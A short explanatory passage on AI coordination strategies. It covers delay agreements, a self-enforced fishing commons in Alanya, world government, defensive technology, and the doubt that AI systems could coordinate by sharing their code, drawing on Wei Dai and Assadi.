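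The logic is sound, but it sets a very high standard. An agreement that delays a dangerous system by five years would not count as permanently strong coordination, yet it could give researchers time to make the system safer, which was the use Wei Dai had in mind. Strong coordination also doesn't always require a central power. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good places. They enforced the system themselves, but they could see who was fishing where, and it is much harder to see how a rival is using its chips.

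A world government could enforce limits more directly, but people would have nowhere to escape to if it were a bad one. Defensive technology avoids that danger and needs no agreement. But it would have to protect a cautious country against AI-designed weapons and cyberattacks, and Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence. He is also cautious about the hope that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, since a system may understand its own neural network no better than a person understands their own brain.
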